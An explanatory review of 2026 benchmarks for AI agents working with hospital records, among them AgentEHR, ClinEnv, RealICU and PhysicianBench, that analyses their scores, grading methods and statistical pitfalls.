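Grok-4.1-fast had the best average score, 0.288. It scored 0.473 on diagnoses, about what an agent would get by submitting 12 categories for a typical patient and getting five or six right. Its prescription score of 0.186 would mean one or two right out of eight. Prescriptions are harder partly because there are 1,813 possible drug groups and the agent is asked before the doctor places the order. Several drugs may also suit the same patient, but only the ones the doctor ordered count as correct.

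The ranking of the models changes from task to task. On transfers, the smallest model, Qwen3-30B, scored 0.317 with RetroSum, ahead of Grok's 0.273. Medical knowledge does not easily explain this result. Qwen3-30B may have submitted shorter lists, since every extra care unit on the list lowers the score.

The comparison with rare cases and MIMIC-III used only Qwen3-30B. With RetroSum and its lessons, the average score fell from 0.212 on common cases to 0.161 on rare ones and 0.155 on MIMIC-III. The two declines followed different patterns. On rare cases, the diagnosis score hardly moved, from 0.251 to 0.233, while the microbiology score dropped from 0.157 to 0.054. On MIMIC-III, the diagnosis score fell from 0.251 to 0.087 and the procedure score from 0.307 to 0.047, but the scores for laboratory tests, microbiology and transfers rose.

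The higher score on transfers is weak evidence of the agent's ability. The MIMIC-III cases have only 5 possible care units, whereas the common cases have 38. An agent that always submitted all five would score 0.333 without reading the record, and Qwen3-30B scored 0.357. An average over six tasks hides this and makes the steep drop on diagnoses and procedures look smaller than it was.

### How runs go wrong

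Many of the failures had little to do with medicine. Liao and colleagues sorted the faults in the agents' runs on the diagnosis task into six types:

- The agent never submits a usable answer.
- It makes exactly the same tool call five times in a row.
- It makes ten nearly identical calls in a row, for example by trying one test number after another.
- It keeps returning to similar calls, more than 15 times in total.
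- It requests a tool or a column that doesn't exist.
- It never looks up the official names of the possible answers.

In failed runs, the agents' most common mistakes were not looking up official names and repeating calls. One agent searched the admissions table for "vomiting" ten times in a row and got no results each time. Another spent about a hundred steps on a patient who had undergone lung surgery, then submitted five diagnoses, including "Lung cancer" and "Pneumothorax", in its own words, which the scoring program does not accept.

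RetroSum had 92.3% fewer of these faults than ReasoningBank, another method in which an agent stores lessons from earlier cases. The reduction is less impressive than it looks because ReasoningBank worked very badly with the weaker models. Nearly 500 of its diagnosis cases reached the 100-turn limit. The figure also counts only faults like those above, so it doesn't measure the change in missed diagnoses.

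### RetroSum and the 29% gain

An agent can stay within the limit on its working text by periodically summarizing its interaction history and continuing from the summary alone, a method called ReSum. But the agent then has to judge what matters before it has seen everything. For example, it might leave a slightly low platelet count out of the summary, then learn twenty steps later that the patient has been taking heparin, which can cause a dangerous fall in platelets. The agent would then need the count but no longer have it.

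RetroSum tries to prevent this in two ways. Every ten steps the model writes a new summary, and to do so it rereads the whole history:

new summary = *M*(last ten steps, all earlier steps, previous summary, question)

*M* is the same language model that runs the agent. Because it receives old and new findings together, it can restore the platelet count to the summary once the heparin appears. RetroSum also keeps the history and adds the summary to it, so the agent can still consult the original results.

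RetroSum can reduce the number of tokens an agent reads, even though it adds a step. In the researchers' comparison, it read about 0.42 million tokens per case, while the plain agent read 2.06 million. The researchers attribute much of the saving to shorter runs, since RetroSum usually finished within 20 to 40 turns.

The second part of the method is a store of lessons. The agent works through 100 practice cases for each task. After each case, the model compares the agent's answer with the correct one and writes advice on choosing actions and writing summaries. For each new patient, the software finds the practice patient with the most similar recent records and gives the agent the lessons from that case.

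The paper's abstract reports gains of "up to 29.16%". This is a relative figure. With Qwen3-30B, the average F1 rose from 0.1639 under ReSum to 0.2117 under the full method:

(0.2117 − 0.1639) / 0.1639 = 0.2916

The score rose by 0.048, from 0.164 to 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent still gets most of its answers wrong. About two thirds of the gain came from the new way of summarizing, which raised the score to 0.196, and the rest came from the lessons.

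The gain also depends heavily on the model and the comparison. With Qwen3-Next-80B, the full RetroSum method beat ReasoningBank by under 4% (0.243 against 0.234), and RetroSum without its lessons scored below ReasoningBank, at 0.213. With Qwen3-235B, the gain over ReSum was nearly 50%, larger than the headline figure, but the researchers tested fewer competing methods on that model. With Grok-4.1-fast, ReSum scored below the plain agent (0.224 against 0.250), so any method's gain over ReSum is larger than its gain over an agent that doesn't summarize.

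### What do the lessons teach?

The agent learns from cases in which the hospital's own entries serve as the correct answers. It could learn better medical reasoning from them, but it could also learn how the hospital's coders tend to describe patients, which would raise its score without improving its reasoning.

Liao and colleagues print examples of both kinds of advice, taken from a patient with a history of dependence on barbiturates, a class of sedatives. One lesson, which is sound at any hospital, is that a positive test for tricyclic antidepressants may only mean that the patient takes them as prescribed, so the agent should not assume poisoning. Other lessons are about coding, such as preserving exact ICD codes and checking them in order to find the most specific category.

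Some of the advice is wrong. The practice patient's reference answer included "Alcohol-related disorders", which the agent had missed. The software's search by meaning had suggested this category for "barbiturate dependence", and the model wrongly concluded that it was the more accurate diagnosis. Alcohol is a different drug, but an agent that followed the lesson would have scored higher on this patient. The code F17.200 stands for nicotine dependence, but one lesson attributes it to cocaine and another to barbiturates.

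Adding lessons raised Qwen3-235B's transfer score from 0.099 to 0.234. The answers to practice cases may also have taught the agent a simpler lesson, which is to shorten its lists because only one care unit is ever correct.

The researchers collected all the lessons from common MIMIC-IV cases and reused them on other sets of cases. With Qwen3-30B, the lessons raised the average by 0.016 on common cases, 0.011 on rare cases and 0.004 on MIMIC-III. The gains may be smaller on the other sets because many of the lessons are specific to the common cases or to MIMIC-IV's format, but good advice could also help less on harder cases. MIMIC-III also comes from the same Boston hospital, so its coders may have the same habits as MIMIC-IV's.

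The paper doesn't settle whether the lessons teach medicine or coding. Researchers could test this by giving the same lessons to an agent at a different hospital, or by having physicians check the diagnoses an agent adds after reading them.

### The best of many attempts

Language models give different answers when they repeat a task, so Liao and colleagues also measured how good the best of *K* attempts was. To calculate this measure, which they call Best@K, they take every possible group of *K* attempts at a case and average the highest F1 from each group.

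Suppose an agent tries a case four times and scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Best@1 is the average, 0.375. Best@2 is the average of the higher scores in the six possible pairs, 0.48. Best@4 is the highest of all four scores, 0.6. The figures rise only because the best score is chosen from more attempts, not because the agent has improved.

A clinic could not obtain such a score, because picking the attempt with the highest F1 requires the reference answer, which the clinic would not have. A doctor could choose among the four lists of diagnoses, but choosing well would require examining the patient's record, which is much of the work the agent was meant to save. The clinic could also use a rule that needs no reference answer, such as keeping only the diagnoses that appear in at least three of the four lists. A benchmark can test that kind of rule fairly, and the result would be a better guide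 to what a clinic might get.

Scores rose substantially with more attempts, both for RetroSum and for the methods it competed with. Liao and colleagues conclude that the task is "fundamentally solvable" and its design reasonable. The rise gives some support to the first claim, since the models could produce better lists than their average score suggests. But the best score from many attempts rises through luck alone, even for an agent that guesses. The rise also can't show that the design is reasonable, because the scoring assumes the reference answers are correct.

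### Later results

Newer models have done better on AgentEHR, though not on every task. *ClinSeekAgent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five of the six tasks, leaving out prescriptions, with 100 questions per task. In the October 2026 version of the results, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 0.388. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.332 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.316.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from January. Prescriptions were Grok-4.1-fast's worst task, and without them its average would have been 0.308 instead of 0.288. Wu and colleagues also allowed up to 200 rounds of tool calls, twice the earlier limit. But they were stricter about when agents could see diagnosis and procedure codes, hiding those of any hospital visit until it was over and always hiding those of the visit in question.

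They also trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B, to imitate the way GPT-5.6 Sol worked through 3,000 AgentEHR practice questions. Its average score rose from 0.195 to 0.356, above Claude Opus 5's. The trained model read 72% of the available tables, up from 36%, and it wrote database queries that combined tables, calculated totals or filtered by time in 53% of cases, up from under 1%. These skills are useful with any hospital record, but the practice and test questions both came from the Boston hospital, so part of the improvement may again come from familiarity with its data.

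Most of the progress since January has been on laboratory tests and procedures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.431 on laboratory tests and 0.455 on procedures, compared with 0.232 and 0.340 for Grok-4.1-fast with RetroSum. Its diagnosis score of 0.470 was almost exactly the same as Grok's. The best diagnosis score in the newer evaluations was 0.511, from Claude Opus 4.6.

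## Does gathering more of the record lead to better decisions?

After Wu and colleagues trained a small model on AgentEHR, it read twice as many of the available tables and its score rose. Training also changed how it wrote queries and may have changed how it chose its answers, so the result can't show how much the extra reading helped. When an agent misses a diagnosis, the score for its final answer doesn't show whether it never found the key test result or found it and misjudged it.

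In *CLINENV*, published in June 2026, Lu, Lin and colleagues present ClinEnv, a benchmark that scores an agent's decisions separately from how much it finds out before making them. They conclude that clinical reasoning, rather than access to information, limits today's models.

### From admissions to decision stages

AgentEHR asks one question per case. ClinEnv follows a hospital stay through a series of decisions by the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. Lu and colleagues built it from 3,509 MIMIC-IV admissions without any manual labeling:

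1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the discharge summary and lists the decisions the attending physician made.
2. The model looks for each decision in the timeline of the stay, 20 events at a time. Each search starts after the previous decision, which keeps them in order.
3. The software ends a stage just before each decision. It also holds back neighboring records of the same drug or procedure, since these could reveal the answer.
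4. The software copies the reference answer, such as a drug name or a procedure's ICD code, from the hospital's tables.
5. Most cases close with a stage that asks for the diagnoses. The reference list includes only the ICD codes for which the model found evidence in the timeline.

The software skips a drug decision if the patient is already taking the drug, and it merges stages that contain fewer than ten events. This produces 9,297 stages, an average of 2.65 per admission, and half of the admissions have at least three. The stages contain 26,043 decisions: 72% are diagnoses, 21% concern drugs and 7% are procedures.

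In one case, a woman with chest pain and fatigue turned out to be anemic. Over the three stages of her stay, doctors examined her upper digestive tract with an endoscope, started an iron supplement, and later added the painkiller tramadol for her ribs.

### Questioning the four sources

The agent begins a case with no clinical data and has to ask for it. GPT-5.4-mini plays four sources, each of which has access to part of the record up to that point and knows only what the hospital recorded:

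- The patient describes symptoms and medical history in everyday language.
- The nurse reports vital signs, fluids and the drugs given.
- The laboratory returns results for tests that the agent requests by name.
- The history source supplies summaries of earlier hospital stays, if there were any.

The agent can make one tool call per turn and has up to 60 turns in each stage. In a published run on the anemic woman, GPT-5.4 checked her symptoms and requested a blood count, which showed low hemoglobin. It also requested iron studies, but none were on file. After checking for signs of bleeding, it chose the endoscopy, as her doctors had. In the next stage it chose ferrous sulfate, while the record listed ferrous gluconate, another iron salt. ClinEnv gives partial credit for similar drugs.

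The software gives the agent considerable help. It specifies which types of decision are due and how many of each. In the first stage, it specified exactly one procedure, whereas her doctors had to work out for themselves that she needed one. Before each new stage, the software also gives the agent the doctors' actual decisions from the previous one, so an early mistake can't lead to more mistakes later in the case, the way it could in a hospital.

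### Coverage, efficiency and waste

*Coverage* is the share of the available facts that the agent obtained. An LLM judge lists the key facts held by each source, checks which ones appeared in that source's replies during the stage, and averages the shares. In one published stage, about a patient with pancreatitis, the agent obtained 35.0% of the patient's facts, 53.8% of the nurse's and 70.0% of the laboratory's:

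coverage = (0.350 + 0.538 + 0.700) / 3 = 0.529

*Efficiency* reduces this figure if the agent makes more queries than there are sources:

efficiency = coverage / max(1, queries / sources)

With three queries to three sources, efficiency would equal coverage, 0.529. With six queries, it would be half that, 0.26. According to the paper's appendix, the software uses a different formula, coverage × facts / (facts + queries), which penalizes queries much less. ClinEnv has about 33 key facts per source, so with three sources (98 facts) and six queries, this formula would give 0.50. The published scores fit the first formula better, since GPT-5.4's average efficiency is 36% below its coverage.

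*Wasted laboratory cost* is the share of the agent's laboratory spending, priced with Medicare's fee schedule, that went to tests the record doesn't support. Requests for results that don't exist count as waste, including the iron studies for the anemic woman, even though her unusually small red blood cells are a common sign of iron deficiency. The measure therefore partly reflects whether an agent orders the same tests as this hospital did.

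### What seven models scored

The newest model in the comparison, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026. In the table, management stages are those where the agent must choose a drug or a procedure.

| Model | F1: all stages | F1: diagnosis stages | F1: management stages | Coverage | Efficiency | Turns per stage | Wasted laboratory cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 0.511 | 0.172 | 0.430 | 0.274 | 9.0 | 10.4% |
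| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.258 | 0.440 | 0.139 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 6.8 | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.254 | 0.416 | 0.147 | 0.331 | 0.281 | 4.4 | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.228 | 0.383 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.105 | 7.6 | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.226 | 0.358 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.090 | 14.1 | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.202 | 0.325 | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.134 | 8.3 | 6.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.197 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.137 | 0.077 | 8.8 | 13.0% |

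GPT-5.4 made the best decisions and gathered the most information. GPT-5.4-nano, a much smaller model, gathered about three quarters as much information in half as many turns. Lu and colleagues argue that models that find more also waste less. However, seven models are too few to establish this, and Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, with low coverage but little waste.

All seven models did far better on diagnosis than on management. But as in AgentEHR, the diagnosis question comes at the end of the stay, when the record already contains the treatments the doctors chose, so the gap doesn't mean that diagnosis is the easier part of medicine.

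The main weakness in management was the choice of drug. GPT-5.4 scored 0.379 on procedures but 0.097 on drugs, and no model scored above 0.101 on drugs. An answer has to specify whether to start, stop, switch or adjust a drug, and it scores zero if that action is wrong. The models chose the right action for 53% to 73% of drug decisions. Lu and colleagues consider this largely satisfactory, but an agent that always chose "start" would have been right for 79%.

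Scores also fell as a stay went on. GPT-5.4's management score dropped from 0.21 at the first management stage to below 0.03 by the fourth. Over the same stages, its queries rose from about four per stage to more than fifty, while its coverage stayed near 0.45. It also lost its lead over the other models, scoring 0.115 on the middle stages of longer cases, compared with 0.134 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.124 for Llama-3.1-70B.

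### Is reasoning the limit?

Lu and colleagues' main evidence is that coverage and decision quality barely vary together. The correlation between coverage and F1 was 0.08 across stages and 0.04 within GPT-5.4's stages, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Decisions also got worse in later stages while coverage held steady. The agent's earlier mistakes cannot explain this decline, because the software replaces them with the doctors' real decisions.

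However, coverage gives every key fact the same weight. For the 71-year-old woman with weakness, the potassium result matters more than anything else in the record. An agent that asked only for her potassium and her drugs could make the right decision with very low coverage, while one that collected nearly all her vital signs could miss the danger. If most decisions depend on a few facts, the correlation between overall coverage and decision quality will be low even when those facts are essential.

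GPT-5.4 may well have missed such facts. It obtained 89% of the nurse's facts but only 25% of the laboratory's. The other models also questioned the nurse most and the laboratory least. Between 60% and 73% of the Llama and Gemma models' laboratory requests were for results that the stage didn't contain.

The steady coverage in later stages is also hard to interpret, because the judge compares the replies from the current stage with the whole record so far, which keeps growing. Obtaining 45% of a longer record means obtaining more facts, so the extra queries were not necessarily useless, although Lu and colleagues suggest they were. A potassium result the agent still has from an earlier stage doesn't count toward coverage unless the laboratory reports it again.

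A weak correlation could have other causes too. Agents may ask more questions when a case is difficult, which would hide any benefit from asking. Management stages average little more than one decision each, so their scores depend heavily on luck. By contrast, coverage and F1 had a correlation of 0.865 across the seven models' averages. Stronger models are probably better at both, so this correlation doesn't prove that gathering more information helps.

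There is little evidence from late stages. The published totals imply that only 1,249 of the 9,297 stages (13%) come fourth or later in their admission, and many of those are closing diagnosis stages. Patients who reach a fourth management stage also had longer and more complicated stays than most of those counted in the first-stage score. A fairer comparison would follow the same patients from their first stage to their fourth.

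Some low scores may not be due to poor reasoning or missing information. The agent knows that one drug is due, but not which problem the drug is meant to treat. In the pancreatitis case, it scored 0 because its answer didn't match the record. One was hydromorphone, an opioid painkiller, and the other was intravenous fluids, but patients with pancreatitis often need both. For the anemic woman, the last reference answer is to start tramadol, but tramadol is already listed among her drugs in the first stage, so an agent that had read those entries carefully would have had a reason not to give that answer.

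ClinEnv therefore shows that asking for more information doesn't reliably improve decisions, but the agents may still have lacked information they needed. A direct test would give the same models the record and check whether their decisions improve. ClinEnv has a "direct mode" that does this, but Lu and colleagues report no scores for it.

### Changing what the model receives

Other 2026 studies have run similar tests. *LongMedBench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) uses the material most similar to ClinEnv's. It follows 335 MIMIC-IV patients through an average of about 20 hospital visits, with 45 medical events per visit, and tests models on finding facts, reasoning about time and making decisions. Search and memory tools helped the models find facts, but their decisions depended heavily on the information immediately in front of them.

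As in ClinEnv, better access to the history helped models look things up more than it helped them make decisions. But if decisions depend on the information a model is given, choosing that information is an important part of the problem. LongMedBench provides little evidence that access to information no longer matters.

*ObGynLongBench* asks the same 1,500 multiple-choice questions with different amounts of the record, which allows a rough estimate of how many errors come from failing to find the evidence and how many from failing to use it correctly. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 17 models, answered 79.1% correctly when given only the relevant evidence and 68.7% when given the patient's full history. About two thirds of its errors with the full history (21 of 31 percentage points) would therefore remain even if it always found the right evidence, so finding the evidence is the smaller difficulty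 here. The full history still produced better results than the same day's records for 14 of the 17 models, though never by more than 7 percentage points.

In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Long, Bao and Wei (2026) reach the opposite conclusion from Lu and colleagues. They tested ten models on 1,000 simulated consultations and found that performance was limited mainly by the models gathering too little information. GPT-5-mini, for example, correctly diagnosed an average of 75% of cases when given all the facts and 41% when it had to ask for them.

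They also divided the work between two models. One gathered the information, and the other organized it, made the diagnosis and checked whether the evidence was sufficient.

| Model that gathers | Model that reasons and checks | Coverage | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 56.4% | 51.5% |
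| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 63.9% | 58.2% |

The small Qwen model was the better gatherer when GPT-5-mini did the reasoning. But changing the gatherer altered the success rate by less than 7 points, compared with 24 to 32 points for changing the reasoner. These results fit Lu and colleagues' conclusion better than Long and colleagues' own. However, the two roles weren't fully separate, because the reasoning model's feedback on missing information influenced the gatherer's questions.

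The source of the cases probably explains part of the disagreement. Most cases come from exam questions and published case reports, whose writers tend to choose facts that matter. A hospital record contains far more information that is irrelevant to any one decision. Having to ask questions reduced GPT-5-mini's success rate on all five sets of cases, but the drop was smallest on the set drawn from real medical records, from 67.5% to 46.5%.

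Giving a model the full record can also make the relevant parts harder to use. *MedLoCoMo* (July 2026) is a benchmark that turns MIMIC-IV histories into synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. It reports that longer context windows, search and memory each helped in some ways, but models remained worse at connecting evidence across admissions than at using evidence from a single admission. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) used *MedLoCoMo* to compare full histories, averaging about 35,000 tokens, with relevant excerpts of at most 7,000.

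On questions that the history could answer, four small models averaged 62% with excerpts and 45% with the full history. Most of that gap comes from one model, Mistral-7B, which produced a valid answer to only 179 of 1,000 questions when given the full history. Without Mistral-7B, the average was still slightly higher with excerpts (60%) than with the full history (57%), though the excerpts contained only about a fifth of the text. The models also recognized questions based on a false premise more often with excerpts (29%) than with the full history (15%).

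The best evidence on treatment comes from intensive care. In *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), senior physicians reviewed 94 MIMIC-IV stays knowing how each one turned out. For 930 half-hour periods, they recorded which actions would have helped and which could have been dangerous. For each period, the models had only the record up to that point and recommended up to five actions. Shen and colleagues varied how much of that record the models received and in what form.

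| What the model received | Gemini 3.1 Pro: helpful actions found | Gemini 3.1 Pro: dangerous recommendations | GPT-5.4: helpful actions found | GPT-5.4: dangerous recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record so far | 15% | 14% | 30% | 30% |
| Current half hour only | 26% | 15% | 28% | 17% |
| Five most relevant half hours | 31% | 22% | 40% | 23% |
| Structured memory | 53% | 30% | 53% | 47% |

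Gemini found fewer helpful actions with the full record than with the last half hour alone, even though the full record includes that half hour. GPT-5.4 found slightly more, but its share of dangerous recommendations nearly doubled. Both models did much better with a structured memory, which combines recent readings with trends, critical events, summaries of the stay and hypotheses about the patient. This memory draws on the same record, so how the information is selected and organized made a large difference. However, each result comes from a single run.

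The memory could also make an agent's suggestions worse. When Shen and colleagues removed the stored hypotheses from a third model, Qwen3-235B, the share of periods in which it suggested at least one helpful action rose from 53% to 60%. They attribute this to anchoring, in which an agent sticks to an early view of the patient despite later evidence. Anchoring could also contribute to the decline in ClinEnv's later stages, where the agent keeps its earlier conversations.

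The advice that covered more of the right treatments was also no safer. When GPT-5.4 used structured memory, nearly half of its recommendations matched an action that the physicians had marked as dangerous. According to Shen and colleagues, agents tend to recognize part of a syndrome and propose the whole standard set of treatments before ruling out reasons not to give them.

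## Can agents complete a specialist consultation and place the orders?

In AgentEHR and ClinEnv, the agent only has to name a diagnosis, a drug or a procedure. A doctor who has chosen a drug still has to order it and write down why. PhysicianBench, which Liu and colleagues released in May 2026, requires the agent to read the record, make the decisions, place the orders and write the note. In May, the best model completed 46% of the 100 tasks. By November, the best score was 62%, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models by a research collaboration of the same name.

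The tasks come from electronic consultations at Stanford. A primary care physician sends a specialist a written question about a patient, and the specialist reads the record and replies with advice on tests, treatment or referral. This suits an agent because the specialist also works without seeing the patient. Liu and colleagues began with 185 cases and selected those that needed at least two steps of reasoning and more than one kind of data. The final tasks cover 21 specialties, from endocrinology and hematology (10 tasks each) to oncology and rheumatology (one each). In 34 tasks the agent investigates a problem or estimates a risk, in 27 it plans treatment, in 26 it prescribes, and in 13 it interprets results.

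### One consultation, step by step

In one published task, the agent plays an endocrinologist. The patient is a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency (a lack of the hormone cortisol) who takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day to replace it. She has written to report tiredness, poor appetite, unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat. The agent has to find the cause of her condition, decide whether her dose is high enough and write a management plan.

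The cause matters because the two forms of the disease need different treatment. In the primary form, the adrenal glands fail, and patients usually lack aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt and blood pressure, as well as cortisol. They need a second drug, fludrocortisone, to replace the aldosterone. In the secondary form, the pituitary gland no longer stimulates the adrenal glands to make cortisol, but they still make aldosterone. Giving fludrocortisone in that case can raise the patient's blood pressure, lower her potassium and overload her with fluid.

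Claude Opus 4.6 made 44 tool calls on this task:

1. It read her problem list, drugs, test results and vital signs. The problem list said only "Adrenal insufficiency, unspecified".
2. It searched for a more specific diagnosis and for a test of the pituitary hormone involved, and found neither.
3. It opened the clinical notes. One recorded that she had the secondary form, which her doctors attributed to long-term steroid eye drops and opioids.
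4. It wrote a plan that gave her the primary form, raised her hydrocortisone to 20 mg a day and added fludrocortisone.
5. It summarized the plan and stopped, without placing any orders.

The agent called the note "very informative" and then contradicted it. It relied mainly on a high level of renin, a substance that rises when the body lacks aldosterone. But the patient's aldosterone was 37 ng per deciliter, which is not low, and she already had high blood pressure.

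Liu and colleagues divide this task into six checkpoints, and the agent passed two. The last column of the table is based on their description of the four failures.

| Type of checkpoint | What the agent has to do | Grader | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | Report the cause, doses, hormone levels, blood pressure and heart rate | Hybrid | Failed |
| Clinical reasoning | Recognize the secondary form and that 15 mg is a low dose | LLM judge | Failed |
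| Clinical reasoning | Propose new morning and evening doses, with reasons | LLM judge | Passed |
| Action execution | Order a cardiology referral | Code | Failed |
| Clinical reasoning | Plan what to do if she doesn't improve | LLM judge | Passed |
| Documentation | Write a complete plan without unsafe advice | LLM judge | Failed |

To pass the referral checkpoint, the agent had to call the tool that creates a service request, giving the patient's number, a code for the referral, a priority and a reason. Unlike MedAgentBench's test server, PhysicianBench's server stores the request, as a hospital system would.

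The instructions include the normal replacement dose (15 to 25 mg a day), mention referrals, and tell the agent to establish which form of the disease the patient has. An endocrinologist who received only the patient's message would have to think of all this unprompted.

### How the graders work

A code grader searches the server for the order. It ignores anything dated before the task began, so an old referral doesn't count. It can also check the drug, dose and frequency. In a task about preventing heart attacks, for example, it might check for a high-intensity statin within the right dose range.

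Hybrid graders check facts that have one correct value but that agents can phrase in many ways. One example is the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which uses age, sex and other diseases to estimate stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation. A program calculates the score from the record, a language model finds the score in the agent's note, and the program compares the two.

LLM judges grade most of the reasoning and documentation. Each judge uses a rubric that lists the required points and correct values, and returns a pass, partial pass or fail. Reasoning and documentation make up 455 of the 670 checkpoints, so the scores depend heavily on how reliable these judges are.

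### Who checked the tasks?

A language model helped draft each task from the original consultation. A clinician then spent about 20 minutes checking whether the instructions were clear, the reasoning was sound and complete, the advice was safe and the facts matched the record. Another language model then edited the task, and clinicians approved or rejected every edit. On average, a task needed at least two rounds of review.

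Nine of the 11 reviewers worked in internal medicine, one of them also in cardiology. The other two worked in emergency medicine and psychiatry. None was an endocrinologist or a hematologist, although a fifth of the tasks come from those specialties. The reviewers checked whether each task reflected the original specialist's answer and made medical sense, so the reference answer is usually one specialist's opinion that generalists found reasonable.

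The specialist's answer is still a better standard than a billing code because it addresses the same clinical question, but another specialist might have answered differently. Claude Opus 4.6 planned to refer the woman to a cardiologist if her blood pressure was still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. Some endocrinologists might also prefer to correct her hydrocortisone dose first, but the grader accepts only an immediate referral.

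To protect privacy, the researchers also deleted some diagnoses, drugs and procedures at random, added plausible but irrelevant ones, and had a language model rewrite the notes. These changes make it harder to guess the answer from the problem list. They could also leave a patient taking a drug for no recorded reason, though that happens in real records too.

### Scores in November 2026

*InclusionMed* used PhysicianBench's agent software and gave each model one attempt per task. The table shows the ten models that ranked highest across *InclusionMed*'s five benchmarks. The checkpoint totals are sums of the paper's failure rates for each type of checkpoint.

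| Model | Tasks completed | Checkpoints passed | Order checkpoints failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 89% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59% | 90% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 88% | 13% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 53% | 88% | 15% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 85% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46% | 87% | 20% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 41% | 80% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 86% | 20% |
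| Kimi K3 | 33% | 80% | 22% |

The order of the top three means little because the standard deviation between runs was 1 to 4 points when Liu and colleagues ran the same model three times.

Most developers' models improved greatly in six months. Google's score rose from 6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 59%, and Anthropic's rose from 32% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 62%. OpenAI's did not improve on the 46% that GPT-5.5 had reached in May. Liu and colleagues published the tasks and graders that month, so some of the gains could come from newer models having been trained on them.

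### Why 89% of checkpoints can mean 46% of tasks

An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and the average task has 6.7. If an agent passes each checkpoint with a probability of 0.89, and its failures are independent of each other, its chance of completing a task is:

0.89^6.7 ≈ 0.46

An agent that gets 89% of steps right would therefore complete only 46% of tasks. By the same calculation, getting 95% of steps right would raise the share of completed tasks to 71%.

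In practice, failures cluster within tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 75 checkpoints, but these fell in only 39 tasks, so it completed 61% of tasks while passing 89% of checkpoints. One reason is that an early mistake can cause later ones. In the adrenal case, the wrong diagnosis made the agent fail a reasoning checkpoint and then the documentation checkpoint.

GPT-6.1 Sol failed 92 checkpoints and Kimi K3.1 Pro failed 132, yet they completed almost the same number of tasks because Kimi's failures were concentrated in fewer tasks than would be expected if checkpoints failed independently. GPT-6.1 Sol often missed a task by only one or two checkpoints. A doctor who checks the agent's work might find its drafts quicker to correct, but the task score doesn't reflect that.

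All-or-nothing grading makes sense for an agent that works alone, because a good note doesn't make up for a referral the patient needed and didn't get. The checkpoint results are more useful for an agent that drafts work for a doctor.

### Does an agent succeed every time?

In May, Liu and colleagues ran 12 models three times on every task and reported three measures: the average share of tasks completed per run, the share completed in at least one of the three runs, and the share completed in all three. The last measure matters most to anyone who has to rely on the agent.

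The table shows the four best models and the best open one, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The reconstructed column is a calculation from the published percentages.

| Model | Single attempt | At least once in three (published) | At least once in three (reconstructed) | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 62% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 43% | 18% |
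| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 37.7% | 43% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 27.9% | 33% | 6% |

The published figures for success at least once don't follow from the paper's formula. For a task with *n* runs and *c* successes, the formula gives the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With three runs and three attempts, a task's result is 1 if the model succeeded in any run and 0 otherwise. The average over 100 tasks must then be a whole percentage, so 57.4% cannot be that average.

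GPT-5.5's figures fit the following split:

- 28 tasks completed three times
- 21 tasks completed twice
- 13 tasks completed once
- 38 tasks never completed

If GPT-5.5 completed 28 tasks three times, 21 twice and 13 once, it had 84 + 42 + 13 = 139 successes in 300 attempts, or 46.3%, and succeeded every time on 28% of tasks. It completed 28 + 21 + 13 = 62 tasks at least once. The same split gives 57.4% if the calculation draws three results at random from each task's three runs and can draw the same run more than once. A task completed once then counts as 1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70 instead of 1, and a task completed twice counts as 0.96. No other split fits 46.3%, 28% and 57.4%.

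The published 28% for succeeding on every attempt doesn't follow from the paper's formula either. That formula, (*c*/*n*)³ for each task, would give 34.7% for this split. The 28% matches the share of tasks with three successes, which is how Liu and colleagues define the measure on the project's website.

GPT-5.5's results varied less between runs than they would have if all tasks were equally hard for it. In that case, it would have completed only about 10 tasks three times and about 85 at least once. By the reconstruction, when GPT-5.5 had completed a task in one run, it completed it in another about three quarters of the time. Trying again would help little with the 38 tasks it never completed. For the 34 it completed once or twice, the outcome depended on the run. As with AgentEHR's best-of-many scores, a clinic couldn't tell which run to keep.

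### Where agents fail

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed checkpoints by type. On average across the 12 models, 50% of failures were in clinical reasoning, 19% in placing orders, 18% in documentation and 12% in data retrieval. They conclude that clinical reasoning is the main bottleneck.

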